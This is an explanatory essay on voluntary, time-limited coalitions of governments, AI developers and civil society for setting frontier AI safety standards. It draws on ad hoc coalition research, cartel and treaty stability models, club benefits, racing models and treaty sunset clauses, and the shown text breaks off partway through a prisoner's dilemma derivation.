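# Time-limited coalitions of governments, companies and civil society for setting AI safety standards

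## What these coalitions are and what they lack

A time-limited coalition for AI safety standards is a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations that works together for a set period. It writes a shared requirement for the most capable AI systems and asks its members to follow it. The coalition has no legal power, even over its members. A company that breaks the requirement may damage its reputation or lose customers, but it pays no fine and can leave. It is uncertain whether such a group can produce a standard that developers will follow. Interest in the idea comes largely from the trouble governments have had with the alternatives.

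A company can train an AI model in one country, run it on computers in several others and sell access almost everywhere, so strict rules in one country do little about a careless developer in another. In November 2026, the signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl).

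No institution can bind every AI developer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding and enforceable coordination is close to impossible for now because of incentives, not bad drafting. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to constrain them through an international agreement. According to the paper, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Most international organisations cannot punish a state or company that ignores them. So far, governments and companies have mostly achieved only transparency, sorting systems by risk, or voluntary restraint.

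Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will change this. They expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging, which seriously challenges hopes that a voluntary coalition can achieve much. But they also conclude from earlier crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health that responses work best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, and they recommend drafting agreements in advance. A coalition's standard could be one of those drafts, even if few developers follow it before a crisis.

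Binding rules also take years to make. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, dates the first proposal to 2021, publication to July 2024 and full effect to 2028. That is seven years, even though the EU already had a legislature. The parties to a worldwide treaty would first have to agree on who writes it.

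Formal technical standards are slow too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s target date planner allows up to three years for a new standard on the default track and up to two on the accelerated track.

Europe has already had to delay a law partly because its standards were late. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amendment took effect that postponed many of them to December 2027 or later (TechTarget, *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, 2026). The lawyer Andreas Splittgerber told TechTarget that the Act defines outcomes, while the standards should give companies a clear list of how to comply. At the end of November 2026, the Commission still faced a request from the European Ombudsman to be more open about how those standards are developed (*Commission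 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). The high-risk duties apply to uses of AI and not to the most capable models as such, but a formal standard for those models would have to go through a similar process.

### Five terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it similarly, as having capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge." The newest flagship model from OpenAI or Google is an example, but it will stop being one when its successors overtake it, even if the model itself has not changed. A rule that names a fixed level of capability will therefore eventually cover the wrong models.

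A safety standard is a shared written requirement precise enough that an outsider could judge whether a developer meets it. One example is a requirement to give an outside tester thirty days with the model before release and to publish the tester's findings. "Test models responsibly" is too vague to be a standard, because two honest readers could disagree about whether a company had done so.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law does not require. In October 2023, the British government asked AI companies for such promises around its AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI responded by publishing its approach to frontier risk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic endorsed the same five British principles. Narayanan and colleagues observe that OpenAI's document largely reflected the company's internal approach, and that some of its provisions no longer apply. For instance, it assigned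 work to a "Superalignment" team, whose job was to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. OpenAI has since disbanded that team, which the voluntary arrangement allowed it to do without asking anyone first.

A governing authority is a body entitled to make binding rules for all relevant actors and to punish breaches. The European Union has this authority over companies that sell AI in Europe, but no body has it worldwide.

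Enforcement means penalizing a party for breaking a rule, as when a regulator fines a developer for skipping a compulsory test. A developer also loses money when a customer leaves for a cheaper rival, but that isn't enforcement because it has nothing to do with a rule. If the customer leaves because the developer broke a coalition's standard, that is enforcement from outside the coalition.

### Ad hoc coalitions

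Political scientists have studied similar short-lived groups, though seldom in technology. Reykers, Karlsrud and colleagues (2023), in *Ad hoc coalitions in global governance*, define an ad hoc coalition as an autonomous arrangement that its members set up at short notice, for a specific task and a limited time. Earlier classifications sorted international arrangements by formality and membership. Reykers and colleagues argue that neither criterion captures these coalitions, which differ from other arrangements in their quick creation, single task and limited life.

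Task Force Takuba is a clear example of a time-limited coalition. France led a group of European states that fought insurgents in Mali from 2020 to 2022, outside EU structures. The table compares it with three more familiar kinds of arrangement.

| Kind of arrangement | Example | Task | Life | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organisation | African Union | Many | Permanent | Usually by consensus |
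| Informal club | G7 | Whatever the leaders put on the agenda | No end date | Agreement among leaders, without a founding treaty |
| Permanent standards body | ISO | Standards in many fields | Permanent | Votes of national standards bodies, stage by stage |
| Ad hoc coalition | Task Force Takuba | Fighting insurgents in Mali | 2020 to 2022 | Among the states that chose to take part |

The last column explains much of the appeal. At ISO, a new project begins with a three-month ballot. A simple majority of the relevant committee's participating members must approve the project, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts, according to ISO's *Voting and membership in ISO*. Near the end, two thirds of the participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Rules like these help a standard win wide acceptance, but they also give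 its opponents several chances to stop it.

Ad hoc coalitions do not include opponents of their plans. In *Ad Hoc Coalitions in a Changing Global Order*, a paper for the German research institute GIGA, Brosig (2022) treats this as one of the main reasons states form them. The European Union requires unanimity in foreign and security policy, and the African Union's preference for consensus gives a determined objector great influence over how other countries use their own resources. He adds that long negotiations do not guarantee a workable compromise.

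Governments also use coalitions to keep control. Both organisations have standing arrangements for military deployment, but governments dislike sending soldiers on someone else's orders, and the units have proved hard to deploy. In a coalition, each state decides what it contributes and takes on few long-term obligations. Brosig finds something similar in health, where donors who work outside the World Health Organization keep more control over their money and get more public credit for it.

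Brosig thinks that, on balance, such coalitions and the international organisations they bypass mostly complement each other, because the coalitions take on work that the organisations cannot or will not do. He grants that a country with few troops cannot send the same ones to both, and that an organisation is unlikely to enter a field once a coalition has occupied it. Organisations can also lend coalitions legitimacy, as the African Union did when it authorised the Multinational Joint Task Force, in which states around Lake Chad fight Boko Haram insurgents. Brosig also warns that military coalitions mostly leave the political and economic grievances behind a conflict unaddressed, so a force can do its job well without bringing peace.

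Nearly all of this research is about states. Most of it covers security, and some covers health. Karlsrud and Reykers, in *Integrating ad hoc coalitions in international conflict management*, link the prominence of these coalitions to the decline of United Nations peacekeeping since 2014. *Peace and security ad hoc coalitions* uses a new dataset to compare how states of the Global South and the Global North contribute. Neither paper covers companies that write their own rules.

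Applying the idea to AI developers therefore extends it to a case it fits imperfectly. The states around Lake Chad pool their troops against an adversary outside the coalition. In a coalition for AI safety standards, the most important members are the developers whose products create the danger, and they would have to restrain themselves while competing with one another for customers. Findings about how quickly states can assemble a force provide little evidence about whether rivals will hold back a profitable product.

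The motives probably travel better. A developer, too, may prefer an arrangement that it can join quickly, that leaves it in control of its own models and that its opponents cannot block. And nothing in the definition by Reykers and colleagues excludes companies. Brosig's own list of examples includes Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which has governments, vaccine manufacturers and civil society organisations on its board. But Gavi dates from 2000 and still operates, which makes it a better example of mixed membership than of a limited life. (Brosig does say that the time frame need only be limited "at least initially".)

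### Members, duration and power

"Voluntary", "temporary" and "multistakeholder" describe separate features of a coalition, though people often treat them as a package. "Voluntary" means that no one can compel the members to act, "temporary" means that the coalition lasts for a limited time, and "multistakeholder" means that governments, companies and civil society organisations all take part in decisions.

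Suppose four governments, six AI developers and three civil society organisations form the Harbour Group. Its one task is to set a standard for testing models before release for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It dissolves after 24 months unless the members vote to continue, and it cannot punish anyone.

Without governments and civil society organisations, the Harbour Group would be a time-limited trade association. Its members may agree sooner, since they all face the same engineering problems, but nobody would represent the hospitals and banks that an attack would hit, and no member could later turn the text into law. If the group instead had no companies, it would be close to the coalitions of states in the research literature, and its governments might write an excellent test that no developer has promised to run.

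If the Harbour Group had all thirteen members but no 24-month limit, it would be a standing forum with the same task and the same lack of power. Nobody would ever have to decide whether it should continue, and a member who disliked the draft could always propose another meeting the following year.

If the Harbour Group kept its members and its 24-month term but could also fine any developer that released an untested model, the four governments would have to pass laws to authorise the fines. Those laws could cover developers that never joined. The group would then be a regulator in those four countries for two years, and a developer could no longer escape the standard by resigning.

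Real arrangements combine duration, membership and power in different ways. ISO is permanent, but it cannot make a company adopt its standards unless a law or contract requires it. Takuba was temporary, and its members were all states. Working out why a coalition in another field failed therefore takes some care. A temporary group with no power to punish anybody may have failed because it lacked that power, in which case lasting longer would not have helped.

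Of the Harbour Group's features, a fixed life is the rarest among AI arrangements. Most AI pledges are open-ended. The Paris Call has no end date, and the French presidency announced it without a timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026). Other pledges have deadlines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. That deadline applied to publishing the frameworks and did not determine when the promises would lapse or when anyone would have to decide whether to renew them. Both kinds of pledge can still provide information about who signs and who complies, but they offer little direct evidence about the effects of an end date because they are not coalitions with a fixed life.

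### Four degrees of success

A coalition can succeed at one thing and fail at the next, so it helps to keep four results apart:

1. The members agree on a text.
2. The important actors sign it.
3. The signatories comply.
4. Risk falls.

Suppose the Harbour Group adopts its cyberattack test in month 20. It then has an agreed text. But if five of the six developers sign and the sixth has the most capable model, the group has not reached the second degree. Which actors are important depends on the risk. For cyberattacks, they are all the developers whose models could do serious damage, including any that never came to a meeting.

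Compliance is hard to interpret without knowing what the text requires. If the test only describes what the five signatories were already doing, all of them will pass without changing anything. OpenAI's 2023 document shows how easily this can happen, since a company that promises to continue its existing practice has little to do to keep that promise. Coalitions have an incentive to write an undemanding text from the start, because it is easier to agree on and attracts more signatures.

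Even full compliance with a demanding test may not reduce the risk. The test might measure the wrong skill, or attackers might use a model from a developer that did not join the coalition. Risk can also fall for reasons unrelated to the coalition, such as better defences at hospitals and banks.

The evidence becomes harder to get with each degree. Anybody can read a text and check the list of signatories. Judging compliance requires seeing what happens inside the companies, often before a product is public. Showing that the coalition reduced risk would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without it, which nobody can observe directly. Claims of success for a voluntary arrangement therefore tend to rest on the text and the signatures, which don't protect anyone by themselves.

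## Why members join and why they leave

A developer can decline to join a coalition or leave when it likes, so it takes part only while it expects to do better inside than outside. That is hard to arrange because much of what a coalition produces also benefits non-members. If five developers hold back models that could help attackers, the public is more willing to trust AI products and legislators feel less pressure to pass strict laws. A sixth developer gets the same benefits without holding anything back, which economists call free-riding.

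If no court or regulator can enforce an agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers keeping it to breaking it. The standard test for this comes from research on cartels.

### Stable coalitions

d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms agree to produce less so that the price rises. The remaining firms sell at the higher price and produce as much as they like, so they earn more than the members do. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

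A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Let M(k) be what each member earns when there are k members, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The two conditions are:

- Internal stability: O(k − 1) ≤ M(k)
- External stability: M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

A firm thinking of leaving a cartel should compare its profit with what it would earn after leaving, which is less than outsiders earn today because the price falls when the cartel shrinks. That loss can be enough to keep the firm in. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has some stable cartel, though it may be small. In their worked example, it has exactly three members, however many more firms the industry contains.

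Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked a similar question about treaties, which no third party can enforce. In both of his models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The FAO, the UN food and agriculture agency, has published a worked version in which ten identical countries share a polluted environment. The treaty settles at three members and achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include any number of countries, from none to all. But when many countries are involved, a large treaty forms only if full cooperation would gain very little over no cooperation.

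McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) point out in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* that "self-enforcing" describes only whether an agreement's membership is stable, not how the agreement is enforced once it exists. The example below likewise assumes that members do what they promised, so it doesn't cover a developer that signs and then quietly skips the tests.

### Ten developers

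Suppose ten developers can each take one precaution, such as a month of outside testing before a release. Each developer that tests loses 3.5 units and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. A developer acting alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so nobody tests. If all ten tested, each would lose 3.5 and gain 10, for a net gain of 6.5 each and 65 in total.

Now suppose some of them form a coalition and test only if testing benefits the members as a group. If k members test, each member gains k − 3.5 and each outsider gains k. A coalition of three won't test because each member would lose 0.5, but a coalition of four will because each member gains 0.5.

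The coalition also stops growing at four members. If one of the four left, the other three would stop testing, because testing would now leave them worse off. The leaver would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. An outsider gets 4 and would get only 1.5 (5 − 3.5) as the fifth member, so it stays out. In a coalition of five, any member could go from 1.5 to 4 by leaving, because the other four would keep testing. Members of any larger coalition would also gain by leaving. Even if all ten developers were members, one that left would go from 6.5 to 9.

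The total gain with four members is 26, which is 40 percent of what all ten could achieve. The four members pay for all the testing but keep 2 of the 26, while the six outsiders share the other 24.

Every developer would rather be one of the six that stay out than one of the four that join, and the model does not determine which four join. The coalition is also hard to start. If only one or two developers have signed, another signature changes nothing, because three members still would not test. Somebody has to bring three developers together before a fourth has any reason to join. A government could do this by inviting them all to the same meeting, even if it has no power over any of them.

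The four developers stay together because each knows that the others would stop testing if it left. This is an unpleasant way to hold a safety coalition together, since one developer's exit would make three more careless. But developers do make promises with such conditions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The condition protects Anthropic from being the only careful company, but it also means that one developer's carelessness can spread to others.

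### Lost business and racing

So far, a member pays for its tests but loses nothing to its competitors. In reality, customers may not wait a month for a tested model when an untested one is already on sale. Suppose that each member also loses 0.5 to every outsider, which gains that amount. With k members there are 10 − k outsiders, so a member now gains:

k − 3.5 − 0.5(10 − k) = 1.5k − 8.5

Each member would lose 1 by taking precautions in a coalition of five but gain 0.5 in a coalition of six, so at least six developers must join before members benefit. With six members, each of the four outsiders gains 9, of which 6 comes from safety and 3 from the members' customers.

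Six members are stable for the same reason that four were, and the total gain rises to 39. But the coalition is also harder to start, so the higher gain does not show that competition helps. Five developers have to commit before a sixth has a reason to, and they would lose money if the sixth did not join. Staying out is also more attractive, because an outsider now does better than a member by 8.5, up from 3.5.

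A fixed loss of 0.5 also leaves out how rivals respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this response. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

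In one case of the model, capability varies over the same range as safety, from 0 to 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. With enmity of 1, the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk for five teams to 60 percent and leads two teams to take every precaution. The model is very simple, so these figures should not be read as forecasts, but they suggest that a coalition could reduce risk without a detailed standard if it made its members less hostile to each other's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing technologies and merging projects.

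They also found that information can raise the risk. If the two hostile teams in the example learn each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because teams that discover they are close cut more corners. This could be a problem for a coalition whose members exchange test results. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the finding partly to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. When chance also affects who wins, openness is often safer than each team knowing only its own capability, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. A coalition may be able to avoid much of the problem by choosing what its members share. For example, a developer can warn others about how a safeguard failed without revealing how close it is to its next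 model.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, are more cautious about the race itself in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The race may have no endpoint, and companies that enter a market late sometimes do better than the first. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to skimp on safety. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

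For those cases, they list five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely:

- Developers trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and others do not.
- A developer gains little by exploiting the cooperation of others.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The ten-developer example quantifies the third and fourth conditions. Without lost business, a developer that tests alone loses 2.5, and a developer that abandons a coalition of all ten gains 2.5. With lost business, both figures rise to 7. Lost business therefore makes it much riskier for a developer to trust the others and gives the others more reason to abandon the coalition.

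### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

A club benefit is a benefit that members receive and outsiders can be denied. In a version of the example without the lost business, each member that tests receives a club benefit. The precaution costs 3.5 and returns 1 to the developer that takes it, so a club benefit of 2.5 makes up the difference. Joining is then at least as good as staying out, whatever the other nine do. Assuming that an indifferent developer chooses to join, all ten join without anyone having to threaten to stop testing.

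A smaller club benefit can reduce membership. With a benefit of 1, testing is already worthwhile for three members, so a fourth can leave without ending the testing. The stable coalition shrinks from four members to three.

| Case | Stable coalition that tests | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extras | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| Each member loses 0.5 to every outsider | 6 | 0.5 | 9 | 39 |
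| Club benefit of 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Club benefit of 2.5 | 10 | 9 | No outsiders | 65 |

The members' gains include the club benefit, but the last column excludes it. The shrinkage depends on the developers being identical and facing an all-or-nothing choice, so real coalitions may not behave this way. Still, a token reward may not have even a fraction of the effect of a large one. If the lost business is added back, the club benefit has to reach 7 before everyone joins.

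Penalising outsiders can have the same effect as rewarding members. The economist William Nordhaus proposed such penalties for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Without them, he argues, climate coalitions tend to be either small or undemanding, a problem he calls the small coalition paradox. In his simplest model, ten identical countries split into five pairs, and their average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient one.

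Members of Nordhaus's proposed climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 percent on all imports from countries outside the club. He estimated that if every other region joined, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year. In his model, small tariffs like this one are enough to hold together a large coalition that cuts emissions deeply.

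Nordhaus chose tariffs because they are outside climate policy and because, in his model, the countries that impose them gain. Most punishments inside a climate agreement involve polluting more, which also hurts the countries that punish. The three developers that stop testing when the fourth leaves likewise hurt themselves.

An AI coalition could copy this only in part. Nordhaus's club consists only of governments, which control their borders. Developers cannot put a tariff on a rival. Governments in the coalition could restrict an outsider's access to their markets, but they would need new laws to do so, as they would to let the Harbour Group impose fines. Nordhaus thought his tariffs would require amendments to trade law.

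Reputation is easier to offer. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) reviewed voluntary programmes in which companies promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. As in an AI coalition, membership is optional and companies and civil society organisations sometimes write the rules together, but the programmes generally have no fixed end. Customers and regulators often can't tell a clean factory from a dirty one, so a company that spends money on reducing pollution may get no credit for it. A label that only members can use partly solves this problem, and one member's use of it does not prevent another's.

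Companies do join for such rewards. By 2010, 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had joined ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management. Joining also seems to have changed how some of them behaved. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analyzed about 3,700 facilities in the United States and found that joining improved their compliance with government regulations. This is encouraging, although obeying existing law is easier for companies than giving up revenue they could legally earn.

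A label's value depends on who else has it. At first, more members make it better known, which attracts others. But a label that every company carries no longer identifies the careful ones. Stricter rules restore its value but drive some members away. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe the same tension in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the ten-developer example, the club benefit is worth 2.5 to each member, however many join. The value of reputation probably changes with the number of members, so it may support a group of leaders better than universal membership.

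### What an AI coalition could offer

Developers could warn one another about accidents and near misses. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that such warnings help companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its member companies in March 2025, though Felstead found few public details of how it works. Such warnings are a club benefit because members can withhold them from outsiders. But if an outsider's model has the same flaw, withholding the warning leaves the flaw in place, and an accident caused by it could hurt members too.

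Testing by government experts has a similar weakness. A government could offer its specialists, and perhaps its secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, only to developers that join. But it has at least as much reason to test the models of developers that refuse. Benefits that improve safety are hard to withhold from non-members, because withholding them creates the danger the coalition exists to prevent.

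Commercial benefits avoid this problem. If the four governments in the Harbour Group bought AI systems only from members, a developer with large public contracts would have a strong reason to join, but one that sells mainly to consumers would have little. The governments would also have to go without the best product whenever an outsider made it, so the policy, unlike Nordhaus's tariff, would hurt those who impose it. Mengesha proposes a related arrangement in which developers file plans for responding to AI emergencies, and the quality of a plan affects whether the developer can sell to the government or use publicly funded computers.

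Insurers could reward members without any decision by a government. An insurer that expected fewer claims from members would have a commercial reason to charge them less, and would lose money if it gave the same discount to a careless outsider. The discount matters only for damage that courts would make the developer pay for, because the developer has no need to insure against losses that victims would bear.

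Legal protection could take two forms. The first concerns antitrust law, which forbids competitors to limit output or divide markets between them. A coalition whose members agree to delay their products looks like the cartels that d'Aspremont and colleagues studied. Felstead reports that developers worry about this and that Anthropic asked in 2024 for official guidance on which safety cooperation is allowed. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can keep a company away, so he recommends that the US government create clear exemptions. These would remove a deterrent to joining that the ten-developer example leaves out, but would not by themselves compensate members for the month of testing.

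The second form is gentler treatment by regulators. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme. The agency promised members no special treatment, but inspection rates fell by 6.6 percent for participants and rose by 8 percent for other firms. Relief from regulation was an important reason for companies in the European Union to join a comparable scheme, but American law forbids many agencies to offer it. If the coalition's standard is weak, governments that offer such relief would give up oversight and get very little in return.

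Even together, these benefits may not be worth more to a leading developer than releasing a model a month early. In the example, they have to exceed the cost of the precaution, minus whatever the developer gets back from it, plus any business the developer loses. Nobody outside the developer knows those figures well, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate them when it negotiates.

### Unequal developers

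Real developers differ from one another, unlike the ten in the example. Suppose one of the ten has by far the most capable model, and its testing gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 4 instead of 1. It would gain 0.5 by testing alone, so it would test even without a coalition. If its testing instead gave 4 to every other developer but only 1 to itself, it would not test alone. Its signature would then matter more than any other, like that of the sixth developer in the Harbour Group.

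Inequality among members can help a coalition begin. Potoski and Prakash report that large or profitable companies took the lead in founding voluntary programmes in the chemical and forestry industries, and that such companies may have more to lose when another firm damages the industry's reputation. The FAO text makes a similar point about treaties, noting that it is easier to see which countries will go first when some gain more than others. Smaller companies may be wary of rules that cost them relatively more. If the leaders write the standard, it may favour their existing practices.

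The example also assumes that everyone knows the costs, the benefits and how many members are needed. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, when players did not know where the threshold was or how bad the consequences would be. AI developers disagree about both the threshold and the consequences.

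Potoski and Prakash observe that a programme's sponsors may tighten the rules once it has become hard for members to leave, and that companies expecting this may never join. An end date would limit how long a developer could be held to the tighter rules. Sponsors can reassure companies by giving them a say in changes or by requiring a large majority to approve them, but these concessions also make it harder to strengthen the standard when the technology changes.

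Finally, employees at technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build. If capable engineers prefer to work for members, the coalition has a club benefit that no government had to provide. Employee pressure can also make a company careful whether or not it joins, in which case the coalition deserves less of the credit. Askell and colleagues assume that developers seek only profit because this is close to the worst case for safety, though they don't believe it. They warn that treating companies this way can help to make the assumption true, and this warning applies to the whole of this theory.

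### Safety as a private benefit

A developer gets some of the benefit of its own safety precautions, and the larger its share, the less free-riding matters. A developer whose model causes a serious accident may lose customers and face lawsuits and strict regulation. In the example, a precaution returns 1 to the developer that takes it. If it returned 3, a club benefit of 0.5 would be enough to get every developer to join. If it returned more than 3.5, every developer would take the precaution without a coalition, and a shared standard would be useful mainly as guidance on how to do it well.

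How much a developer gains from making its model safer depends on the risk. It has a strong reason to reduce wrong answers on its own, because they annoy paying customers, who can move to a competitor. Askell and colleagues give two reasons why the incentive is weaker for other harms. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they may not pay more for a safer one. Some victims also aren't customers, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Similarly, a hospital attacked with the help of an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer, and may not be able to find out which model the attackers used.

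An accident can also damage developers that had nothing to do with it, if the public or legislators blame the whole industry. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want careless ones in the coalition, and to help pay for the benefits that would attract them. Careless companies don't have the same reason to join, since they bear only part of the damage they cause. For the largest risks, a developer's losses are also limited to what it owns, even if the harm to others is many times greater.

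## What an end date changes

A developer that would bear only part of the damage its models cause has a weak reason to join a safety coalition, so the burden of joining matters. An end date reduces that burden. It is usually set by a sunset clause, which ends an arrangement at a set time unless the members renew it.

An end date can matter even in a voluntary coalition, where a developer can leave whenever it likes. A developer that leaves halfway through a two-year term has to explain itself to customers, journalists and its own staff, but it can complete the term and decline a second without breaking its promise. Having this respectable way out may make members less likely to leave early.

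### Why governments choose short agreements

Most of the evidence on end dates comes from treaties. Because treaties are legally binding and made between states, they are an imperfect guide to how companies would behave in a voluntary group. But as with a voluntary group, no authority can reliably force states to keep their promises.

Limited terms are normal in international law. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos assembled a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that more than half have an end date (*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, 2019). The share is just over half for environmental agreements and over 80 percent for economic ones (*The Continent of International Law*, 2020).

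Koremenos attributes limited terms to uncertainty. A price shock or a new technology can change who gains from an agreement, and sometimes nobody knows how it will work until the parties have tried it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model in which the parties learn from experience how the gains are divided and then renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) predicts that states will choose limited terms more often when they face more uncertainty or dislike risk more, and less often when such terms are burdensome. Her data supported all three predictions.

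Simple percentages also show the pattern. In an earlier sample of 145 agreements, Koremenos (2009), in a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*, found this kind of uncertainty in 80 percent of economic agreements but only 48 percent of environmental ones. Uncertainty is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing laws and institutions around a negotiation also significantly affect how long states make their agreements.

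The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how an end date can help countries reach an agreement. It gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues that they could not have settled this in a permanent agreement. With a limited term, every country could accept the 1962 quotas for a few years and bargain again later. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The United States probably joined only because the term was limited, since the agreement went against its free-market principles.

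AI developers have a similar problem. A company that leads today may accept a test that suits its current models but fear being stuck with it after a rival finds a cheaper way to be safe. A smaller company may fear that the leaders will permanently write their own methods into the rules. Both can more easily accept an agreement they will reopen in a year.

Limited terms can also make a standard more precise. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan concluded four successive agreements on American exports of cotton and other farm goods. The total value of the exports changed each time, some later agreements dropped tobacco and tallow, and the fourth added supply periods, maximum quantities and rules on paying for shipping. Koremenos contrasts limited agreements with some permanent human rights treaties, which she considers so vague that they hardly require states to change what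 they do. A promise "to test models responsibly" could also last forever, because it is too vague to require much change.

Negotiators also seem to reach time-limited agreements sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as time-limited and other short-term ones. When a deal will last, each side has more to gain by holding out for better terms. The comparison doesn't prove that end dates save time, because states may prefer permanent agreements for harder subjects. Renewals can also cancel out the time saved. If a permanent standard took twelve months to negotiate and a temporary one took six, renewing the temporary one twice, with six months of talks each time, would bring its total to eighteen.

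None of this shows that agreements with end dates achieve more. Koremenos's data show when states choose such agreements, which is evidence of their usefulness only if states generally choose well, as she argues they do.

### Correction without expiry

A coalition can correct a standard without letting it expire. Many proposed AI treaties would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such proposals and reports thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so increasingly dangerous models fall below any fixed threshold. Under one proposal, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple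 of months. In both cases, the existing rule stays in force during the review.

States also reopen treaties when they learn something important. Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that governments renegotiate treaties protecting foreign investors after discovering the treaties' legal and political consequences.

An end date changes what happens if the members disagree. Under an ordinary review, a developer that likes the old test can keep it by blocking a stricter one. If the old test is about to expire, blocking its replacement leaves no test at all. This puts pressure on a developer that values the coalition, but gives more power to one that would be happy to see it end, because that developer can end the standard by preventing a renewal, without having to persuade anyone to abolish it.

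A short term has other drawbacks. Good engineers may not want to work for an office that will close in a year, and members may put off expensive changes, hoping the rule will lapse first. A standard can also expire at a bad moment, such as just before several developers release much more capable models. The most serious objection, however, concerns how members behave when they know the coalition will soon end.

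### The last round

Suppose two developers each decide in every round, perhaps each time they prepare a new model, whether to restrain themselves or race. The table lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

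If they know the game will last ten rounds, both race in round ten because there is no future cooperation left to protect. Both can predict this in round nine, so restraint then would gain them nothing, and they race in that round too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first. With perfectly rational players, the coalition fails on the day it starts, and extending the game to a hundred rounds would not help.

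An uncertain end changes this. Let p be the chance that another round follows the current one, and suppose each developer restrains itself until the other races, after which it races forever. If both keep to restraint, each expects 3 per round for as long as the game lasts. A developer that races now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if:

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

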